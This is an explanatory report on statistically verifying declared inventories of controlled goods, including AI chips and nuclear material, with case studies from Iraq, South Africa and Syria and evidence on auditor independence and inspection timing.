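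A functional test is the best ordinary method for detecting an empty casing or a dummy, such as a replica AI server. It cannot distinguish between genuine items of the same model, so the inspector also needs the serial number.

To verify a device that has a cryptographic identity, the inspector sends it a new random number, which the device signs with a secret key stored in its hardware. The inspector then checks the signature against the manufacturer's record. A recording of an old answer will not work, because the number is different each time. The signature does not establish where the device is or whether someone has removed other valuable parts. Older goods without a built-in key need another method.

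Time is often the main constraint on checking. If scanning a label takes one minute, reading an engraved number takes ten and a functional test takes an hour, 294 checks would take about 5, 49 and 294 hours respectively. These times are assumed, but differences this large can make the weaker test a sensible choice for finding honest errors. Even at a recognition rate of one in five, the 1,475 label scans needed for a 95% chance would take only about 25 hours. However, those scans would not detect a replica with a convincing label.

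A practical compromise is to read the serial numbers of 300 random items and run functional tests on a random 60 of them. If everything passes, the regulator can say that fewer than about 1% of records have the wrong serial number or list an item that doesn't exist, and that fewer than about 5% of items would fail the functional test. It should report the two limits separately.

### Photographs, video and items sent by post

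On a visit, inspectors can handle an item, choose the test on the spot and confirm the item's location. But a visit to a distant site can take days, so regulators are tempted to check too few sites. Getting a photograph takes about the same effort for each additional site.

A weak check of every site can be more effective than a thorough check of a few. In the example with 100 sites, thorough visits to three random sites had a 3% chance of finding the one with the false items. Suppose the regulator instead asks every site for photographs of three random items, and an examiner recognises one false item in five from a picture. The bad site will send three false pictures, so the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

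The advantage disappears if the holder can forge pictures that always pass. The regulator can make this harder by naming the items only when it asks for the pictures, setting a short deadline and requiring a new code word beside each serial number. The code word shows that an unedited photograph is recent, but the holder can still edit the picture or photograph one item several times with different number plates. The location data in an image file come from the holder's equipment, so they are no more reliable than another declaration from the holder.

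Live video is harder to fake than photographs or recorded video because the inspector can ask the holder to turn the item over, open a panel or walk back to the door without a break in the picture. A live inspection takes staff time for both the inspector and the holder, and may be unacceptable at a secret site. The inspector still can't weigh the item or be sure that a familiar-looking room is the one it appears to be.

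If the holder mails an item to the inspector, the inspector's own laboratory can run the best authenticity tests. But the item is out of use for days and could get lost in the post. Its arrival also shows only that the holder could obtain it, not that it was at the recorded site. This method suits small, portable goods whose authenticity is in doubt, but it is impractical for a missile or a hospital irradiator.

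Remote checks are most useful when combined with some visits. Inspectors could visit a random sample of 60 photographed items. If all 60 matched their photographs, up to about 5% of the accepted photographs could still be misleading. The visits would also give the regulator an error rate for the remote method, which the trials of remote monitoring in Ukraine lacked.

### From discrepancies to an estimate

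Under the IAEA's sampling plans, a single false item in the sample counts as detection. The manual then allows inspectors to examine the whole stratum, let the plant improve its records before another inspection, or calculate how much the discrepancy affects the total.

Before doing any of these, inspectors should check that the discrepancy is real. If a test wrongly rejects 1% of genuine items, 294 tests on a completely genuine stock will produce about three false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is about 95%. Retesting the rejected items with a more accurate test can remove most of these false alarms. If no better test exists, the regulator can set a number of failures it will tolerate before concluding that something is wrong. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that calculates the sample size and this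 cut-off together, allowing for both missed cases and false alarms.

Inspectors should establish the cause of each real discrepancy, because different causes support different conclusions. If three of 300 records are wrong, one might have a mistyped serial number, another might list an item that is now next door, and the third might list an item that nobody can find. The regulator could then report that about 1% of records are wrong and about 0.3% of items are missing. Holders will often have an innocent explanation, which inspectors should accept once they have seen the item or a document that the holder does not control. Items whose absence remains unexplained should still be counted as missing.

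The cause of the errors may also show that the sample is too small to generalise from. If all three errors came from one storeroom, inspectors should check the rest of that storeroom before assuming that errors occur at the same rate elsewhere. They should report the extra checks separately because they did not choose those items at random.

Finally, the estimate for the whole register has to weight each stratum by its share of the register. Suppose the 258 checks of dangerous items find 5 errors, and the 294 checks of ordinary items find 12. Pooling them gives 17 errors in 552 checks, or 3.1%, but dangerous items make up nearly half of the sample and only a tenth of the register. Their error rate of 1.9% implies about 19 false records among 1,000, and the ordinary items' rate of 4.1% implies about 367 among 9,000. The weighted estimate is therefore about 387 false records, or 3.9% of the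 register.

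## Finding holdings that were never declared

Inspectors who draw their sample from a register cannot find an item that has no entry, however many records they check. If 300 sampled records all prove accurate, the share of false records in the register is likely to be at most about 1%, but any number of items could still be undeclared.

To find those items, the authority needs evidence from outside the register. Checking the shelves of sites that inspectors already visit is cheapest, followed by checking the records of suppliers, customs offices and scrap dealers. Searching undeclared sites costs far more and usually requires a tip or some other reason to look there.

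### From the shelf to the record

A floor-to-book check adds little to the cost of a visit that inspectors are making anyway. Choosing items at random is difficult without a list, but inspectors can number the rooms, racks or containers on a site plan, draw some at random and look up every item inside them in the register. The plan should come from someone other than the holder, such as the fire service, because a holder can omit a room from a plan as easily as an item from the register.

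Suppose inspectors look up 300 items this way and find no record for 6 of them. About 2% of the items on the shelves are then undeclared, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. The interval should be wider if undeclared items tend to be in the same rooms. If the register has 9,800 records for these sites and all of them are genuine, the sites hold about 10,000 items. The check provides no evidence about items kept elsewhere, such as in a second warehouse.

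### Comparing supply with declarations

A supplier's sales ledger covers all the items sold, including those in places no inspector has visited. The authority adds up everything suppliers shipped and subtracts everything it can account for.

| Entry | Units |
|---|---|
| Shipped by suppliers | 1,000,000 |
| Declared by holders | −900,000 |
| Retired | −20,000 |
| In transit | −30,000 |
| Left to explain | 50,000 |

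The remaining 50,000 units, or 5% of shipments, could be undeclared stock. They could also include units that owners scrapped without telling anyone, units that left the country, and shipments that a supplier recorded twice.

Each number in the balance has its own error. If the errors are independent and typically 5,000 units for shipments, 9,000 for declarations, 4,000 for retirements and 6,000 for goods in transit, the typical error in the result is √(5,000² + 9,000² + 4,000² + 6,000²), or about 12,600 units. The 95% range for the true gap is then roughly 25,000 to 75,000 units.

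The balance also assumes that the declared units exist. If 4% of them did not, only 864,000 would be real and the gap would grow to 86,000. A holder who has sold items illegally can keep the sale from showing up in the balance by continuing to declare them, so the authority also needs to check that declared items exist.

If suppliers record serial numbers, staff can match units one by one and identify the last known buyer of each missing unit. Ten missing units at each of 5,000 buyers would suggest poor paperwork. If 40,000 of the missing units went to one distributor, inspectors should visit it first.

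Outside records have gaps too. A sales ledger may start after some items were already in use, and it rarely covers resale. Customs records, which could help track AI chips, omit domestic sales and smuggled goods. Recyclers' records can confirm that an item is gone, but they should include its serial number, since a vague disposal certificate could cover almost any missing item.

Gaps in records can be mistaken for evidence of hidden weapons, as happened in Iraq. Iraq secretly destroyed much of its chemical and biological arsenal in 1991 and kept poor records of the destruction. UN inspectors therefore spent years trying to explain the difference between what Iraq had once had and what they could verify. The American and British governments took much of this difference as evidence of hidden weapons before they invaded in 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the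 country afterwards, found some old munitions but no stockpiles.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear plant operators calculate a similar balance for each accounting period. They take the opening stock, add what arrived, and subtract what left and the closing stock. They call the result "material unaccounted for". Any nonzero result for rifles means that someone has made a mistake or a rifle is missing, but measurement error alone will produce one for plutonium in powder or solution, and some of the plutonium also sticks inside the pipes.

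Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the typical error in its balance is 1% of that, or 80 kg. The IAEA considers 8 kg enough that someone might be able to make a bomb. A loss of 8 kg would be indistinguishable from measurement error in this plant's annual balance. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 95% chance of detecting a loss, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the typical error, or 264 kg.

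More frequent balances make smaller losses detectable. The plant processes about 667 kg in a month, so with monthly balances the typical error is 6.7 kg and the detectable loss falls to about 22 kg. But a thief could take a few kilograms each month and stay below that level. Adding up the monthly results would help to detect this, unless a faulty scale has the same error every month.

Once a plant has mixed a kilogram of powder with the rest, no one can trace it to a particular buyer if it goes missing, as they could with a numbered unit.

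### Estimating from two overlapping lists

When no supplier has complete records, the authority can sometimes get a second incomplete list from a source independent of the register, such as repair firms. The overlap between the register and the second list gives an estimate of how many items are on neither. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

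Suppose the register has 8,000 items, the repair firms' list has 5,000, and 3,600 appear on both. The repair list includes 3,600 of the 8,000 registered items, or 45%. If it also includes 45% of all the items in the country, the total is 5,000 ÷ 0.45, or about 11,111. In general, if the lists have *a* and *b* items and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*.

The lists together contain 8,000 + 5,000 − 3,600 = 9,400 different items. Subtracting these from the estimated total of 11,111 leaves an estimated 1,711 on neither list. Another 1,400 are on the repair list but not in the register, so the authority already has a lead on those. That makes about 3,111 undeclared items.

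Chance would typically move the estimated total by only about 70 items. A bigger risk is that the two lists tend to include the same items, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a country has 10,000 items, half at large companies and half at small ones. Each list includes 80% of the items at large companies and 20% of those at small ones, and within each group the lists are independent.

| | Large companies | Small companies | Combined |
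|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| On each list | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| On both lists | 3,200 | 200 | 3,400 |
| Estimate | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,353 |

Combining the lists gives an estimate of 753 items on neither, when the true number is 3,400. Estimating separately for large and small companies gives the right answer here, but in practice the authority may not know which differences between holders matter.

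Other errors make the estimate too high. If the repair firms mostly served companies that had never registered, the overlap would be unusually small. Typing errors also reduce the overlap by preventing matches. If mistyped serial numbers hide 10% of the true matches in the original example, the overlap falls to 3,240 and the estimated number on neither list rises from 1,711 to about 2,586. Staff should therefore look for near matches before doing the calculation.

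Deliberate concealment breaks the assumption of independence, because someone hiding a stock will try to keep it off both lists. If a smuggler has 5,000 more units and never registers them or sends them for repair, the lists and the estimate of 11,111 stay the same, although the true total is about 16,111. A third list can help test whether the same items tend to appear on two lists, but it can't reveal items kept off all three. The method is good for estimating what careless record-keeping has missed, but the authority should not use the estimate as an upper limit on hidden stock.

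### Searching beyond declared sites

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes cooperative verification from unilateral techniques, such as satellite images and intelligence work, which do not need the inspected state's help. Unilateral techniques are useful for finding places to inspect, but they rarely establish what is inside them.

Even a fairly accurate satellite search produces many false leads. Suppose 5 of 10,000 buildings contain hidden stock, and analysts flag 80% of these along with 2% of the rest. They will flag about 204 buildings, of which 4 contain hidden stock. An inspector who visits a flagged building therefore has about a 2% chance of finding something, which is about 40 times the chance at a building picked at random.

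Electricity records can narrow the search if the hidden activity uses a lot of power, as data centres and some methods of enriching uranium do. The records come from the grid operator, so they are harder for the holder to falsify. But a holder can run its own generator, and some holdings, such as stored rifles, need hardly any electricity.

People who work with hidden items may know exactly where those items are. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper on agreements that would have to rule out undeclared AI computing, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of verification, and satellite images as a less robust supplement. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but note that the results depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

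If 50 people know about a hidden stock and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With five people it is under 10%. Fear of the same security service could keep all 50 silent, so the true chance may be much lower. Informants can also lie or repeat rumours, so inspectors should confirm their reports by visiting the site.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for such visits through challenge inspections. Any member state can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state has no right to refuse, although it can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what inspectors see. A three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request it considers abusive.

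No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. An accuser could expose its intelligence sources, invite a retaliatory request and look foolish if inspectors found nothing. An authority that relies on challenge inspections should therefore be able to start one itself, without waiting for an accusation from a rival holder.

The IAEA can request special inspections. In 1993 it asked to visit two sites in North Korea after its samples contradicted the country's account of its plutonium production. North Korea refused and announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker and colleagues note that a regime can presume that a refusal indicates a violation. This presumption may justify a penalty, but inspectors still have no estimate of the hidden stock.

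### Iraq and the move to completeness

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in place. Iraq was meanwhile running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre the inspectors had been visiting, in buildings they did not inspect.

After the war, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave inspectors much wider access. Satellite images and a defector's information helped them decide where to look. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as an inspection team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme the following month, and in September inspectors found documents describing work on a weapon.

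Even with this access, inspectors did not get a full account quickly. Iraq disclosed a 1990 plan to use its declared reactor fuel in a bomb only in 1995, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes. Inspectors had been able to check the quantity of that fuel, but not what the government intended to do with it.

The discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme led the IAEA to try to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as accurate. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. States that adopt it must declare more, including uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors also get access to more places and can take environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared material.

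### South Africa's past production

When South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, it had run an enrichment plant outside international safeguards for years, so IAEA inspectors had to establish whether its opening declaration included everything the plant had made. They could count the uranium on hand, but they could not tell from that count whether there had once been more.

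The calculation compares the declared stock with the plant's historical operating and accounting records. It relies on the fact that enrichment moves uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, between streams without creating any. The amount in the feed should therefore equal the combined amount in the product and the waste, apart from small losses.

Suppose a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 711 kg of uranium-235. If the waste is 0.45% uranium-235, it contains about 449 kg, which leaves about 262 kg for the product. If the waste is really 0.425%, another 25 kg must have gone into the product, and 25 kg is the amount of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium that the IAEA treats as significant. A small error in old waste measurements could therefore make it seem that enough material for a bomb is missing, or conceal that it is.

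In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA expanded its investigation to include the weapons programme, and South Africa let inspectors visit former weapons sites and interview people who had worked there. In September 1993 the agency reported that the declared stock was consistent with its estimate of production, but acknowledged that the historical figures were uncertain.

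South Africa's original declaration covered the enriched uranium, even though the government had not yet admitted what it had used the uranium for. The production records were useful because they contained many entries over many years, covering feed, waste and daily operations. Forging all of these consistently would be difficult, though not impossible, and the records still came from the holder. A register of current holdings would have been much weaker evidence. Authorities should require holders to keep production records long after the goods are gone.

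### What inspectors found in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a deadly chemical attack in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all 27 declared production facilities and all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 were destroyed. The declaration was very accurate if judged only on whether the items it listed existed.

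Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. The government repeatedly amended it, and by May 2026 inspectors had resolved only 7 of the 26 issues they had reported since 2014. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had been unable to verify.

Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) recounts that Syria used sarin, a nerve agent, against civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The declared chemicals had left the country three years earlier, so Syria must have kept some or made more, and in either case its declaration was incomplete.

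Inspectors had good reason to think that weapons were missing from Syria's declaration but could not locate them. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the other member states suspended some of its rights. In the OPCW's *Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025), the director-general described 11 years of obstruction by the former government.

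A new government took power in December 2024 and let inspectors begin visiting sites in March 2025. By that October, inspectors had deployed five times and found evidence of nerve agent at a previously undeclared site, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. They also sampled decaying buried barrels, which contained a chemical warfare agent. Further samples in January 2026 revealed a second agent.

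The largest find came in May 2026, when a team visited undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central areas. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reports more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals. Some of the rockets were the type used in the Ghouta attack, according to UN News' *Syria*.

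In June the new government added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to the declaration. ThePrint, reporting on a UN briefing in September, also mentions a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. The OPCW had not verified any destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014.

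In early November an OPCW team also identified equipment that had probably been used to produce or deploy chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA's report *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*.

Nobody can yet estimate how much remains. The former government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and thought that at least four might require declaration. Applying that rate to the rest would be a mistake, because inspectors chose high-priority sites and avoided places too dangerous to visit. The list of more than 100 also leaves out any location that has not appeared in informants' accounts, documents or intelligence.

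Cooperation makes the search easier, but the new government does not know everything its predecessor hid. It had handed over more than 100,000 documents by October 2026, but its foreign minister said the former government had concealed or destroyed other records and that land mines were hindering the work. A holder that inherits items from a dishonest predecessor can therefore submit an incomplete declaration in good faith.

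Finding an undeclared item also does not secure it. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Inspectors should seal or guard such items as soon as they learn of them, even before identifying them.

### What a clean search supports

A search that finds nothing supports only the conclusion that inspectors using the stated methods found no undeclared stock above a stated size. The authority should state what size of stock each method would probably have detected and what the method could not cover. The table uses the error from the supply balance above and assumes that the balance showed no gap, that inspectors recognised everything they saw, and that they chose sites and items at random.

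| Means | What a clean result makes unlikely | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of shipments against declarations | A shortfall of more than about 41,000 units | Smuggled units, and missing units that holders still declare |
| 300 floor-to-book checks at declared sites | More than about 1% of items there being undeclared | Stock at any other site |
| Visits to 60 of 400 unlisted buildings | Hidden stock in 20 or more of the buildings | A single hidden store, which inspectors had only a 15% chance of visiting |

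The chance that a hidden stock exists after a search finds nothing also depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. Suppose there was a 20% chance of a large hidden stock, and the search had a 70% chance of finding it if it existed. After the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.80), or about 7%. If the search had only a 10% chance of finding a smaller stock, finding nothing would lower a 20% chance to about 18%.

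For a state with only a standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA normally concludes each year that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It extends that conclusion to all nuclear material only if the state also has an additional protocol in force and the agency's completed evaluation found no indication of undeclared material or activities.

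## Choosing the inspector, the notice and the penalty

Sampling and searches can catch holders who lie, but a regulator would rather holders kept honest records from the start. Whether they do depends partly on what they expect to lose by lying, which in turn depends on who inspects them, how predictable the visits are and what happens when an inspector finds something wrong.

### When lying pays

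Suppose a company could gain $5 million by selling some of its registered items while continuing to declare them. If it has a 5% chance of being caught, a $100 million penalty costs it $5 million on average, which only cancels the gain. The penalty must therefore exceed $100 million. In general, honest reporting pays if

*p* × *s* > *g*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *s* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from lying. The condition assumes that the holder cares only about money and knows the chance of detection. Many holders are more honest than that, and others may underestimate the risk.

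The chance of detection also depends on the recognition rate. If inspectors visit a quarter of sites each year and that rate is one in five, a holder with one false item faces at most a 5% annual chance of detection.

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), the cheapest policy combines few inspections with the highest possible penalty, because inspections cost money and fines do not. But a company worth $20 million can't pay more than that, so deterring it from a fraud that would gain it $5 million would take a detection chance of more than 25%. The threat of losing a licence can add to deterrence if the licence is worth more than the company could pay in cash.

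Punishing innocent holders also weakens deterrence. Suppose holders face a 5% chance of inspection and a $100 million penalty, and inspectors miss 20% of the liars they inspect and wrongly condemn 5% of the honest holders. The expected penalty is then $4 million for a liar and $250,000 for an honest holder, so lying adds only $3.75 million.

The chance of detecting a false entry grows over time. If the chance is an independent 5% each year, it reaches about 40% over ten years. A penalty of about $12.5 million is then enough to offset a $5 million gain, provided the penalty is the same whenever the entry is detected. The regulator should therefore keep old declarations and be able to penalise false ones years after they were made.

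### Lighter treatment for holders who come forward

Kaplow and Shavell mainly argue that regulators should let violators confess in return for a smaller but certain penalty. A violator who cares only about money will confess only if that penalty is no more than *p* × *s*, the chance of detection multiplied by the full penalty. With a 5% chance of detection and a $120 million penalty, staying silent costs $6 million on average. A 50% discount would leave $60 million to pay, so nobody would accept it. A penalty of $5.5 million would persuade violators to confess, and it would still exceed the $5 million gain from the violation. The regulator would also save the cost of investigating them.

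Such an offer can reward late disclosure. If it stays open after the holder learns of an inspection, the holder can lie and confess only when an inspector is on the way. With a 5% chance of an inspection, this strategy costs an average of 5% × $5.5 million, or $275,000, which makes the fraud very profitable. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for people who confess when the police have little evidence and a small one when the police already have a lot. For a register, the large reduction should end before the regulator announces a visit or asks about particular items.

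Honest mistakes need different treatment, since the holder gained nothing from them. Heavy penalties can make holders hide errors if the penalty for reporting an error is also high. Suppose a clerk finds that 40 items are missing. Reporting the loss would bring a $1 million fine, while hiding it carries a 5% chance of a $10 million fine, or $500,000 on average. The company saves money on average by staying silent, and doubling both fines would not change that. Cutting the fine for prompt reports to below $500,000 would make reporting cheaper. Companies should also protect the clerk, who may fear for their job even if the company pays nothing.

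A thief could describe a sale as an honest loss to get the lighter treatment. The regulator should therefore investigate a random share of reported losses and any unusual pattern. It also needs inspections to find violations that holders haven't noticed, because they can't report these even when reporting would earn them a discount.

A holder that reports no errors may not be the safest one to skip. When Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to several kinds of violation, the authority inspects people who admit nothing most often, and inspects others less often the more serious the violation they admit. It still inspects some people who admit minor violations, because otherwise a holder could report a few wrong serial numbers to avoid questions about a large theft.

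### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Even a large penalty has little effect if inspectors don't report what they find. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to make auditors more honest in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, some of the state's most polluting plants had needed a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. The rules already stopped an audit firm from working at the same plant for more than three years in a row, and dishonest auditors could lose their certification. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480), when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

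The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
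- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also arranged back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had reported readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) at 73% of plants, while the back-checks found such readings at 19%. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

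Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, while the back-checks found only 14% in that range.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system accounted for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

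The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More accurate audits made every violator more likely to be caught, but only the worst were likely to face severe penalties.

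Random assignment of plants shows that the package worked as a whole, but not how much each part contributed. Testing every combination of random auditors, central pay and back-checks would have meant eight groups of about 59 plants each, and the researchers judged their sample too small to test the parts separately.

The researchers found some weaker evidence on individual parts. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that back-checks could happen there too.

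Some audit firms in the trial worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme. But the trial did not estimate the separate effects of random assignment, central payment and the higher fee.

The parts probably depend on one another. A plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and back-checks help less if auditors need a reputation for leniency to win their next contract. A regulator that copies only the cheapest part cannot count on the same result.

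Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. The reform also did not solve the problem of missing reports, since between 26% and 36% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year.

Back-checks should work even better for a register of numbered items, because a serial number should stay the same between two visits. Pollution can change, which gives a dishonest auditor an excuse for a mismatch.

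### Who should inspect

| Inspector | Access | Skill | Independence from the holder | Cost to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder's own staff | Constant | Know the site and the goods | None | Very low |
| Supplier | Whatever the sales contract allows | Best at recognising its own products | Weak, because it wants to keep the customer | Low |
| Auditor chosen and paid by the holder | Whatever the holder agrees to show | Trained in sampling, but may need technical help | Weak | Low |
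| Government inspector | Legal powers within one country | Varies with training and pay | Usually good, but weaker if the government owns the goods | High |
| International body | Whatever the treaty allows | High in established fields such as nuclear materials | Good, though member states control its budget and mandate | High |

The holder's staff are best placed to do frequent counts, since nobody else is there every day. A supplier is more useful for checking authenticity, because its engineers can recognise a replica that would fool a general inspector. The chip designer Nvidia, for example, does its own site checks. But a supplier that reports a fraud may lose a customer and reveal that it sold to the wrong buyer, so its clean reports are weaker evidence than its reports of problems.

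Auditors can be much more independent if the regulator assigns and pays them, as in Gujarat. Companies usually choose their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest that also affects audits of AI developers.

Government inspectors are not necessarily better than private auditors. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to have failed. An inspector who sees the same manager every month may befriend the manager or hope for a job, which is known as capture. Rotating inspectors makes this less likely, but each newcomer has to learn the site. For complicated sites, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. Random back-checks by another organisation can then help catch inspectors who have become too lenient.

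Holders may object that outsiders will learn military or commercial secrets. This is a good reason to let holders cover unrelated equipment and to keep the inspectors' notes on site, but not to let holders choose the inspector. If a site is too secret for outside auditors, a government inspector with a security clearance can go instead. An international body makes most sense when the holder is a state, since a government's inspectors can't be independent of that government.

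Most registers need more than one kind of inspector. In a register of 500 sites, for example, holders could count their stock every month, assigned auditors could visit every site once a year, and government inspectors could repeat the audit at 100 sites chosen at random. The regulator would then have an error rate for the auditors as well as for the holders.

### Warning and timing

Unannounced inspections can still be easy to predict. Inspectors usually arrive at American nursing homes without warning, but they tend to follow a regular schedule. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that the homes made less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern.

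*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that homes increased staffing and improved care in response to an inspection, then dropped nearly all of these changes afterwards. The ratings still predicted which homes were better. By analogy, predictable visits may be good enough to rank holders by the quality of their records, but they will probably understate the usual error rate.

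*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* estimates that making visits less predictable would raise effort as much as increasing the number of inspections by 10%. The estimate comes from a model fitted to the nursing-home data, not from a trial. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *How Inspections Shape Life and Death in US Nursing Homes*, Shi describes the change as essentially budget-neutral.

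Visits remain partly predictable if every site gets exactly one per calendar year, even on a random date, because staff who see an inspector in March know that another won't come before January. The regulator can instead give each site a one-in-twelve chance of a visit every month, regardless of when it was last visited. Each site would still average one visit a year, but about 35% of sites would go a full year without one and 12% would go two years. A rule that no site goes more than two years without a visit would prevent longer gaps, though visits would become more predictable in the last few months before the deadline.

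*Midterm Review* (2026), a theoretical paper on the timing of reviews, derives conditions under which a random date is better than the best fixed date. Random timing is not always better, but it has a clear advantage when holders can move or borrow items between visits.

More frequent visits can also be less effective. Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports an experiment, run with the government, that randomly varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited fish markets. People posing as shoppers asked for hake to check whether vendors were still selling it. Predictable visits became less effective over time as vendors moved their sales to other days and markets, and frequent visits were less effective than infrequent ones.

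Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this result with a model in which each visit teaches vendors how to avoid a fine. Suppose a vendor can make $20 by selling hake, the fine is $100 and the chance of a visit is 30%. Selling openly would cost $30 in expected fines, so the vendor doesn't sell. If the vendor learns a $5 way to hide the fish that works 60% of the time, the expected cost falls to $17 ($12 in fines plus $5 for hiding), and selling becomes profitable. Doubling the visits would make it unprofitable again if hiding still worked only 60% of the time. But if the extra visits taught the vendor to hide fish 80% of the time, the expected cost would still be $17.

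The vendors hid their hake, or put it on ice and claimed to have caught it in August, before the ban. Inspectors of other goods should therefore vary what they check as well as when they visit. If inspectors always scan labels and never open casings, a holder who knows this can put valid labels on empty casings.

The researchers also tested a campaign to discourage people from buying hake during the ban. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018), an earlier version of the study, estimated that the campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of random monitoring. The government later expanded it. A weapons regulator has no shoppers to persuade, but it could ask repair firms and second-hand dealers to refuse unregistered items.

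Some evidence also favours announced inspections. The Ontario Trucking Association's *Announced Truck Inspection Campaigns Make Lasting Gains* describes a study of nearly 10 million truck inspections in which large firms improved their compliance before announced campaigns, and the effects lasted for weeks afterwards. A scheduled visit can similarly prompt a holder to find misplaced items and correct old records, which improves the register but makes the visit a poor measure of how accurate the register normally is.

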